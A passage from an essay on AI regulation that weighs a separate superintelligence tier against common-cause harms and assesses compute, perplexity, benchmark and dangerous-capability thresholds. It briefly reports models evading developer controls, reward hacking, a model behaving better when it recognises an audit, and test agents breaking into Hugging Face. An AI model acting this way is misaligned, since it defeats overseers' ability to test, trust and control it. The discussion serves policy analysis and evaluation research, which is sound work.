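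The group agreed on more policy than the public dispute suggests. It wanted developers to disclose their safety measures and independent auditors to examine frontier systems during and after training. It opposed giving current AI autonomous control over critical systems, and wanted governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion. So Narayanan and Kapoor accept some duties that apply only to frontier developers and take effect before a product goes on sale. These duties don't require a category called superintelligence, and much of what the group proposed would fit inside a graduated regime.

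In their 2026 reply to Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the more "extraordinary" an intervention is, the stronger the justification it needs. They call an intervention more extraordinary the more it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people other than the wrongdoer, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Voluntary testing before release ranks low on this scale, and could give defenders time to prepare. Licences that let a government decide which models the public may use rank much higher. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience is politically harder to achieve, because it needs money and cooperation from many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. They think Washington has neglected resilience for that reason.

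In October 2026 Narayanan was still defending the thesis, on The Ezra Klein Show episode *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026). The following month he and Kapoor started a research organization called STABL with Rishi Bommasani, another AI researcher. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), which announced the organization, keeps the central prediction that people and organizations will limit the speed of change more than AI's capabilities will. But while the 2025 essay discussed recursive self-improvement only briefly, measuring it is first on STABL's research agenda. The founders expect capabilities to continue improving quickly, and criticize people who defend existing institutions as though they should never change.

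Kapoor and colleagues suspect that common tests exaggerate how close AI is to doing research alone, because those tests favour tasks whose answers are easy to check. In their first trials, they gave frontier agents open-ended AI research tasks, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the trials as models improve. If reviewers begin to accept the papers, Narayanan and Kapoor will have the early warning they want, though governments would still need time to act on it.

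## The case that the division separates harms with common causes

Narayanan and Kapoor see no need for a separate regime because they expect people to keep AI under control. Other critics would object to the division even if superintelligence were coming next year. They think the harms people suffer from AI now are connected to the catastrophes they fear later, so a law that treats the two separately will miss part of the problem. They make four independent claims: that researchers never defined the two groups properly, that small harms can add up to a catastrophe, that the same faults cause both, and that talk of superintelligence diverts attention from people who need help today.

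### What "near-term" and "long-term" mean

Academics argued about time horizons before they argued about tiers. By 2019, researchers who studied AI's effects on society often sorted themselves into a near-term camp, which worked on problems such as privacy and biased algorithms, and a long-term camp, which worked on AGI and superintelligence. That year, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University wrote about bridging the two. They described near-term challenges as immediate ones with "fairly clear players and parameters" and long-term concerns as less certain. This description mixes when a problem arises with how well people understand it.

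In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Prunkl and Whittlestone separated four matters of degree that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" combine: how advanced the AI under study is, and how soon, how certain and how extreme its effects are. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, for example, had defined near-term issues by date, as those society already faces, but long-term issues by how advanced the AI would have to be.

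This confusion led people to answer arguments that nobody had made. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone also thought that researchers who saw only two camps had neglected the lasting effects of existing systems. For example, automated decisions might entrench inequality for generations, or people might gradually stop expecting any privacy.

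OpenAI's argument for separate rules assumes that failures above the capability threshold could be worldwide and permanent, while harms below it are familiar and manageable. A supporter of the two-tier approach can reply that it divides AI by capability alone, but the argument still needs capability to predict how severe and permanent the harms will be, which it does imperfectly. For example, a dictatorship that used today's face recognition to find every dissident might stay in power for a very long time, and a superintelligence regulator would not examine any of the AI involved.

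Laws often rely on imperfect proxies like this. A minimum driving age is a poor measure of maturity, but it is easy to check and most countries have one. The objection would be much stronger if somebody had shown that a capability threshold misses many of the most serious cases. Prunkl and Whittlestone did not try to count how many it misses.

### How ordinary harms could become a catastrophe

In a 2023 television interview, Hinton distinguished his own fears from those of Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, whose concerns he did not consider "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that this contrast is a mistake. Most writers on extinction imagine what she calls a decisive catastrophe, in which a superintelligence abruptly destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. She adds an accumulative kind,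 in which many smaller disruptions weaken society over the years until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She compares this to climate change, where individually trivial emissions add up to a significant total.

In the decisive case, the trouble would come from one system that can reach almost everything and grows stronger with every resource it seizes. In the accumulative case, many unrelated systems would each damage one part of society, such as the job market or the press. The damage would then spread through particular connections, and each failure would leave society less able to repair the next.

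Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040, in a world where nobody has built a superintelligence. Fake images and tailored propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and criminals can break into homes by hacking smart refrigerators. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots begin, and disinformation makes it harder to restore order. Hospitals and communications fail, and regional conflicts grow into wars while governments are busy with crises at home.

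The cyberattack, which blacked out three continents at once, would have required very capable AI, and both California's SB 53 and Anthropic's framework already treat major cyberattacks as a danger from frontier models. A regulator of the upper tier might therefore have prevented the collapse by stopping the attack, though society would have remained fragile.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that many civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites COVID-19, a local outbreak that disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is weaker evidence than she suggests, because the same connections helped to distribute vaccines and most economies recovered within a few years. She also sees no inherent reason to find the accumulative path less plausible than the decisive one. She may be right, but she gives no probability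 for either, and she wants researchers to run simulations before anyone relies too heavily on the idea.

### A worked example

A smaller hypothetical case shows who would be in charge as harm grows from telephone fraud to a national payments failure.

| Stage | What happens | Responsible regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Criminals clone customers' voices with cheap software and empty their accounts. | Police and the consumer agency (lower tier) |
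| Shared defences | Most banks buy fraud detectors that use the same AI model. The detectors also freeze the accounts of many honest customers. | Banking supervisor (lower tier) |
| Distrust | After two years of fakes, customers ignore genuine messages from their banks. | None |
| Bank run | A fake video shows a bank's chief executive admitting that it is insolvent. Customers rush to withdraw money, and detectors at every bank mistake the rush for fraud and freeze accounts. | Banking supervisor and central bank (lower tier), after the run has begun |
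| Systemic failure | Few people believe the central bank's denial. Wages and shop payments stop. | National government, with emergency powers |

The superintelligence regulator never becomes responsible, because no model approaches its threshold. If the banks' detectors used a frontier model, a frontier regulator might have tested it. But the tests in Anthropic's framework of June 2026, for example, would not reveal that forty banks depended on the same product. SB 53 would not help either, since it counts damage as catastrophic only if a single incident causes it.

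The example is a much better argument for strengthening the lower tier than for abolishing the upper one. Neither the police, the consumer agency nor the banking supervisor was responsible for dealing with the growing distrust, and that gap would exist with or without a superintelligence regulator. A government could close it by asking one body to watch for harms that build up across sectors, as financial authorities already watch for dangerous levels of debt. A government that had promised AI companies almost no new rules below the threshold could not do this. The failure is also recoverable. President Franklin Roosevelt closed every American bank in March 1933 and began reopening them within about a week. A permanent collapse would require several such failures at once, as in Kasirzadeh's scenario.

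Kasirzadeh's own proposal keeps two levels of oversight. International bodies would monitor advanced AI development, somewhat as they monitor nuclear materials, and a network of sector regulators would track how smaller harms combine. She opposes running the two levels without contact, because risks can then accumulate in places that neither monitors. Her paper is therefore compatible with separate institutions for superintelligence, provided that they share data with the other institutions.

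### The same faults in both tiers

Critics of the division argue that certain faults in AI companies cause ordinary injuries now and could cause disasters later. The faults they mention most often are opacity, concentrated power and weak accountability. Their argument does not depend on small harms growing into large ones.

Opacity is the clearest example of a common cause. A rejected loan applicant and an inspector deciding whether a laboratory may train its next model both need to know why an AI system did what it did, and often nobody can tell them. Kasirzadeh notes that work on understandable models began with social harms and has since led towards mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts inside a neural network do. Safety researchers hope to use it on far more advanced systems. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, ask whether the failures of present-day AI are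 small versions of the alignment problem. They leave the question open because people who disagree about superintelligence also disagree about what such failures prove.

Concentrated power is another common cause. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that flaws in a few companies' models could spread through thousands of products. Those companies would also decide how to use a superintelligence if they built one. Weak accountability is a common cause too, because a company that has never had to pay for the harm its products do has little reason to be careful with the next product.

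However, harms with a common cause do not necessarily need the same regulator. Rust weakens both bicycles and bridges, but only bridges need government inspectors. Some harms also lack the supposed common cause. A lender can discriminate with a simple formula that anyone can read, and a superintelligence might escape from a small, honest company that was fully liable for its mistakes. The argument is strongest for measures that address the common causes directly, such as independent audits, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. These would be useful in both tiers, and a government that confined them to superintelligence would lose most of their benefit.

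### Whether talk of superintelligence distracts from present harm

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of language models by Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Within days, the four replied that the letter had misused their work. They said it focused on imaginary powerful minds while companies were exploiting workers, taking people's data, filling the internet with synthetic text and images, and concentrating power in a few hands. They wanted regulators to make companies disclose what they build and answer for its effects.

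Part of this reply is the argument from common causes. The accusation that talk of catastrophe distracts people from immediate harms is separate, and easier to test. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate social harms, or emphasized its benefits, and then asked how worried they were about various risks. If the accusation were right, those who had read about catastrophe should have worried less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs.

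The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without reducing their concern about present harms, which remained higher throughout than their concern about extinction. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes was careful to say that debate about long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

This is good evidence against a simple version of the claim, in which frightening people about the future makes them forget the present. It is weak evidence about legislatures, because a committee that spends a week on superintelligence cannot spend the same week on hiring software, whereas a survey participant can worry about both. Reading a few headlines is also very different from living through years of campaigning, and people who say they are worried may not vote or donate accordingly. To test the claim on legislators, researchers would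 have to compare hearings, staff time and bills before and after superintelligence became a prominent subject.

California's record is mildly reassuring. In its 2025 session, the legislature passed both SB 53, on frontier models, and SB 243, on companion chatbots. But California's legislature is full-time and has a large staff, and one session cannot show which other bills it might have passed.

Campaigners for strict rules on superintelligence might gain support by talking about the AI that people already use. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have failed to produce lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot relate the warnings to their own lives. In their message tests, public concern rose when the messages described nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health.

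### Preemption and OpenAI's policy paper

The suspicion that a focus on superintelligence distracts from current harms is strongest when directed at companies, because a firm that sells current AI can benefit if people think the danger lies in future systems. OpenAI's 2025 recommendations, which opposed a patchwork of state laws and called for few new burdens on existing systems, are an obvious example.

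Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, made a related complaint about *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a 13-page paper by OpenAI's global affairs team from April 2026. The paper proposed public wealth funds, shorter working weeks and other ways to prepare for the economic effects of superintelligence. Leicht pointed out that such changes are enormous political undertakings that will not happen by themselves. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he called the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". He wanted OpenAI to put its lobbyists and political money behind the ideas instead.

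OpenAI had introduced the paper as a "starting point for discussion" that others should challenge and refine. That fairly describes a short list of ideas, but it doesn't address Leicht's point about effort. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode AI thought the paper was more concrete than its predecessors and liked its suggestions on auditing and incident reports. He also noted that Brockman was the largest donor to Leading the Future, a political group that had campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act. Lehane's September essay shows that OpenAI was by then asking Congress for mandatory rules, so "nihilism" seems too strong a word for the company's present position, though it could have been accurate in April.

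Preemption gives companies a more direct way to avoid rules. In 2025 Congress considered a bill with a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation, which would have covered many laws on ordinary AI as well as any on frontier models. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that Amodei opposed the freeze in a newspaper essay and asked for a federal transparency law instead. The Senate removed the freeze from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

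The next major proposal was narrower. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft that would stop states from regulating AI development for three years and give the federal government more access to the most powerful models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. LawAI reports that Trahan agreed to work on the bill because of the cyber capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview. Fear of advanced AI had therefore helped win support for overriding the states, as critics of the division would expect. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought the draft did too little about those dangers.

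### Anthropic's leaked bill

That same month, Anthropic told Congress to leave state laws alone unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that the company had shown to congressional offices. The bill's main condition, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), was that the government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of a catastrophe as large as those SB 53 covers, caused by a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

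The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would not have to defer to the department or to independent evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, found further weaknesses. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Commerce could never set standards for them or define what makes a model safe. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits, since laboratories could choose and pay them. Calvin noticed that the judge would have to consider how blocking a model might harm its developer, users and the public, but would not have to consider the harm of leaving it available. Hashim did praise the draft's provisions on company security and automated AI research.

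The draft would have overridden state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It would have left child-safety laws in force. States would therefore have lost most of their powers over catastrophes but kept many of their powers over everyday harms, which is almost the opposite of what the distraction claim predicts.

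An Anthropic spokesperson at first defended the text, saying it represented the company's June framework and contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". After several days of criticism, Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, gave a longer answer, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said preemption should be narrow and promised to revise that part. He pointed out that the thresholds for harm came from California law and that the draft preserved companies' liability under state common law. He also defended the role of the courts, arguing that a power to halt models is open to abuse, and compared that role to the way courts deal with urgent dangers in workplaces.

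Mowshowitz rejected the comparison. He argued that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, for which a court can weigh costs against benefits, but that some mistakes with frontier AI would be impossible to undo. He would let the government block a model before the dispute goes to court. OpenAI bases its case for separate rules on the same premise of irreversible harm, which Mowshowitz was using against another AI company.

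On 7 December, after Bullock wrote that people should now judge Anthropic by its actions, Amodei published his own account. He said congressional offices had asked to see the framework in legislative language, and that his team had gone further than it should have, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He accepted responsibility for the mistakes of presenting the text as if it were a complete bill and making its preemption too broad. He had not read the text, and a Chinese account, 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), quotes him as saying it was never a serious attempt to pass a law. In a real attempt, he wrote, he would have read every word twice, as he had with SB 1047, a failed 2024 California bill for which he had personally drafted alternatives.

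This is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's statement in October that Congress should act on the policies in the draft. Amodei's promises are clearer. He said that Anthropic would support all five principles in his November essay, and that federal law should serve mainly as a minimum that states could exceed, according to a Chinese translation of his post in 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车* (2026). Legislators may soon test these promises, because Democrats take control of both chambers in January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

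Amodei's post also angered people who want less regulation. They asked why the head of a private company was designing American law, and some accused him of using safety rules to suppress open models that compete with Claude. These critics saw self-interest in his support for strict bills, as safety advocates had in a weak one. The companies' interests also sometimes differ. In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic backed opposing bills on liability for AI catastrophes (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*).

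A company's motives are a good reason to read its proposals closely, but we can't tell from them whether a proposal is sound. The details of the leaked draft are more informative. A bill that lets laboratories choose and pay evaluators who aren't held to any public standard is weak regardless of intent, and it would be just as weak if it covered hiring software.

### Agreement on measures without agreement on reasons

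Stix and Maas offered a way for the two camps to cooperate without settling their dispute. They borrowed from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do while leaving aside their reasons. It suits disputes that nobody can resolve soon between parties who share an urgent practical problem. Their best-known example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The philosopher Jacques Maritain, who took part in the preparatory work, recalled that people of opposed beliefs had agreed on a list of rights on condition that nobody asked them why.

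Stix and Maas feared that policymakers would treat a divided field as a set of interest groups and ignore it. In 2003 a public quarrel between the nanotechnology researchers Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley reduced their field to a caricature and, Stix and Maas suggest, weakened its political influence. By contrast, scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete goals, kept in touch with Soviet colleagues and helped to prepare the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. These cases are suggestive, but Stix and Maas chose them to illustrate their point, and the treaty had many other causes.

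Stix and Maas had in mind an incompletely theorized agreement, in which everyone wants the same measure. The joint statement that Narayanan and Kapoor made with the forecasters behind *AI 2027* comes close to this, since the two sides wanted the same audits despite expecting different futures. The Obernolte–Trahan draft was instead a compromise that traded something one side wanted for something the other side wanted.

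The method works less well for measures that only one camp wants, such as a ban on superintelligence or a licence to train models. It can also fail after a law has passed. Suppose both camps vote for an audit agency, and the agency can afford only one more team. It must choose whether that team will check hiring software for bias or test whether a new model can escape its developer's control, and the choice depends on the reasons that the agreement left out. Legislators could prevent this dispute by giving each kind of audit its own budget and staff, but that would divide the agency into two tiers.

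## Can a line between the two tiers be measured?

A government that puts some AI systems under stricter rules must say which ones, and it cannot measure superintelligence directly. Comparing a model with the best experts in nearly every field would take a very long time, and the model would have to exist first. Legislators and developers therefore use a proxy, such as training compute or a test score. A good proxy has to meet four conditions:

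- A regulator can measure it before the danger arises.
- It rises with the danger.
- Developers cannot cheaply change the reading while leaving the model just as capable.
- It keeps its meaning as methods improve.

A low enough threshold avoids most of these problems, but it also restricts harmless work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, looked for a definition of the work that a slowdown should restrict. They wanted one that experts would apply in the same way and that would still work if companies relabelled their projects. They noted that a very simple definition, which counts everything an AI company does, would meet both requirements. They proposed a narrower one anyway, partly so that companies could use their remaining computing power for safety research. Any threshold therefore has to be judged by how much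 harmless work it would restrict as well as by how much danger it would miss.

### Training compute

Most laws and proposals draw the line by training compute, because a developer can calculate it before training starts. It is roughly the number of chips multiplied by their speed and by how long they run. A company would have to hide expensive machines or falsify their logs to report a false figure.

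| Law or proposal | Threshold (FLOP) | What begins there | Time on 10,000 H100 chips |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10²² | Advance reports and approval | 17 minutes |
| EU AI Act (Commission guidance) | 10²³ | General-purpose model | 3 hours |
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10²⁴ | Ban on training | 28 hours |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Presumed systemic risk | 12 days |
| Anthropic's June 2026 framework | 10²⁵, plus a financial test | Duties for large developers | 12 days |
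| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Duties for frontier developers | 4 months |

The times assume that each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, the speed used for the estimates in MIRI's proposed treaty. To leave a safety margin, the treaty's ban on training would start at a hundredth of the level where California's duties begin. California's threshold goes back to President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, when no publicly known model had reached it.

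A fixed compute threshold covers less each year, because developers learn to get the same performance from less computation. If training efficiency improves by a factor *g* every year, the computation needed for a given level of performance falls tenfold in ln 10 / ln *g* years. With *g* = 3, that is about 2.1 years. After that time, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need only 10²⁵, which is below California's threshold.

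Threefold a year is close to the best-known estimate. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. Their range was five to fourteen months, so a tenfold fall could take from 17 months to almost four years. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the gain had risen to about fourfold a year, at which rate a tenfold fall would take 20 months. Epoch AI has since refined the method by calculating how much of the improvement in frontier models came from extra compute and how much from better software.

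The American threshold already seems too high. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports a disclosure by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, often much less, including some that advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that figure in a single training run. SB 53 still covers a company that has trained even one model above the threshold, but its duty to report on each new frontier model would not extend to models below it.

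A threshold on training compute leaves out the capability a model gains from computation while someone is using it. A reasoning model, for example, improves its answers by writing out long chains of intermediate steps. Producing one token, a word or part of a word, takes roughly two operations for each active parameter, so a model with 100 billion active parameters would use about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to write 100,000 tokens of reasoning about one problem. That is two billionths of the compute used in a 10²⁵ FLOP training run, but the reasoning may determine whether the model solves the problem.

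Distillation is another gap, because a small "student" model trained on the answers of a large "teacher" acquires much of the teacher's skill for a fraction of the computation. In January 2025, DeepSeek improved six smaller models this way, using about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its R1 model. The AI Act's preamble counts computation used to generate synthetic data, so a European developer should include the computation used to generate the teacher's examples. The preamble does not clearly count the much larger amount used to train the teacher.

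Compute remains more useful for measuring companies than for measuring models. Kaplan still considers it perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. A limit on the total compute a company uses to improve its models would be harder to avoid by making training runs more efficient, but a regulator would need a definition like Westover and Sheffield's to decide which work counts.

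### Perplexity

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, would rather measure the results of training than the resources it uses. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argues that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. Developers usually follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers and useful actions.

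Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. Before each token of a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the *N* tokens that actually came, the log-perplexity, or loss, is

*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*, with *n* = *N*

and the perplexity is *e* to the power *L*. A model that gave three correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 would have a log-perplexity of 0.77 and a perplexity of 2.15. It would be about as uncertain as a person choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

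Pachocki's figures, such as 0.91, are log-perplexities, since even a perfect predictor has an ordinary perplexity of 1. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists the main values and the abilities Pachocki associates with them. The two middle columns below convert the values, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as Raschka describes.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities |
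|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Usable step-by-step reasoning |
| Current models | Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Above 45% | Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% | Further transformative abilities, as yet unknown |

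Perplexity has advantages as an early warning. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and it remains informative after models can answer every question on an exam correctly. It might also provide warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test.

OpenAI may not be far from the range where Pachocki expects the next surprises. 机器之心 puts the log-perplexity of an unreleased OpenAI model from November at 0.732. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. At the recent rate, OpenAI would go from 0.732 to 0.70 in two and a half months and to 0.68 in four. At the old rate, it would take about 17 months to reach 0.70 and 28 to reach 0.68. A government that wanted to set the first limit at 0.70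 might have very little time to write the rule.

Pachocki concedes that other companies' results are not directly comparable, because OpenAI measures its models on its own source code. He also concedes that nobody knows how low the score can go, and that a small drop near the lowest possible score might correspond to a large gain in ability. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) adds that the test set is small, and that a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens may have affected the trend.

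Tokens also complicate comparisons between companies. Suppose two models both give the next word a one-in-eight chance. The first treats the word as one token, so its loss is ln 8, or 2.08. The second splits the word into three tokens and gives each a probability of one half, so its average loss per token is ln 2, or 0.69, though it predicted the word no better. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic's models would look closer to the danger under a limit based on loss per token. Researchers can correct for this by measuring loss per character, and OpenAI employees replied that the adjustment was easy.

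### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures on 4 December. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The main one is that it ignores reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reproduces the comparison, which uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks:

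| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, all had a loss of 0.279, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

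In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. He took 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download and corrected for differences in how they split text into tokens. At a fixed perplexity, their capability scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half (uncertainty range 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points by which the best such models improved overall. If the result holds for the leading companies, a limit would at most halve the speed of their progress. They might progress faster than that, since reinforcement learning would be one of the few ways left to compete. OpenAI's models gained about 20 points between GPT-4o and o3 in under a year, with almost no change in loss.

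Kaplan's second objection is that developers could game a limit by making their loss look high. According to 机器之心, they could do this without weakening the finished product by changing the last phase of pretraining, adding a second training objective, or letting the format of the test data drift away from what the model knows. Customers do not buy a model for its loss, so a higher loss would hardly affect sales. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that can never write the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but may be as capable as any other. An honest auditor would catch that trick but might miss a learning rate chosen to raise the loss. Davidmanheim thinks that perplexity is still harder to game than most alternatives.

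Third, Kaplan fears that a limit on pretraining would push laboratories towards heavier reinforcement learning, in which a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue the reward instead of the task. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, misaligned behaviour was less common in models with stronger pretraining. The average score for such behaviour fell from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2, the largest. Kaplan rightly calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only because it recognized the audit.

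The data are a strong argument against a limit on perplexity alone, but Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". The two companies' positions are closer than their public exchange suggests, since Kaplan would also keep loss as an early warning, alongside capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up research.

### Combined benchmark scores

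A single benchmark becomes less useful for comparing models as their scores approach its maximum. Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a broad exam from 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it, GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4.1 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating, and a legal threshold of 95% would never have applied to any model. Companies have stopped reporting their MMLU results.

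The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this by joining many benchmarks into one scale. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online explainer, describes, it uses item response theory, a statistical method also found in school testing. The method gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and chooses the values that best explain all the known results. In its simplest form, the expected score is

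1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *a* says how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Researchers can add harder benchmarks as old ones wear out, and they can score a model that has taken only some of the tests. Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The index accounts for reinforcement learning much better than perplexity does, because it measures the finished model. It is also harder to game, because a company that wanted a low score would have to make its product worse or lie about it.

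But the score is imprecise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives ranges of 151.5 to 158.4 for Gemini 3 Pro and 149.0 to 157.0 for GPT-5.2. A threshold of 153 would fall inside both ranges, and either company could argue that its model was below it. Epoch estimates that the best score has recently been rising by about 16.6 points a year, so these ranges cover five or six months of progress. Scores also depend on how much computing time the tester allows. Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration but tested OpenAI's models as the public can use them.

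A general score can also hide a specific danger. If two of 40 equally weighted benchmarks tested hacking, a developer that raised its model's scores on those two from 20% to 90% would raise the average by only 3.5 points, although the model might now be able to break into hospital computer systems. Epoch's method is more complicated than an average, but any single number for overall ability has this problem. A specialized system for designing proteins might also be dangerous, and it could not be tested on most of the benchmarks.

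The index may also overstate ability. Most benchmarks have answers that a computer can check, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remain weaker at judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of research task that AI completes 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length people infer from index scores. The inferred lengths were 33 and 41 times too long. A high score would therefore be a poor reason to declare that a model surpasses the best experts in nearly every field.

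### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Evaluators can instead test for the abilities they fear. They might ask a model to break into a simulated company network, correct a mistake in a virology procedure, copy itself to another computer or carry out a piece of AI research. Such tests measure danger more directly than the other candidate measures, and would catch a model whose skill at hacking is obscured by its average score.

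These tests come late, however. A developer can test unfinished versions during training but not before a model exists, and a dangerous model may already be running inside the laboratory when the evaluators start. Testing can also do harm, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Passing a test proves that a model has an ability, but a model that fails may have been prompted badly or may succeed later with better tools. The tests are also becoming harder to write. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to automated AI research are getting harder to measure.

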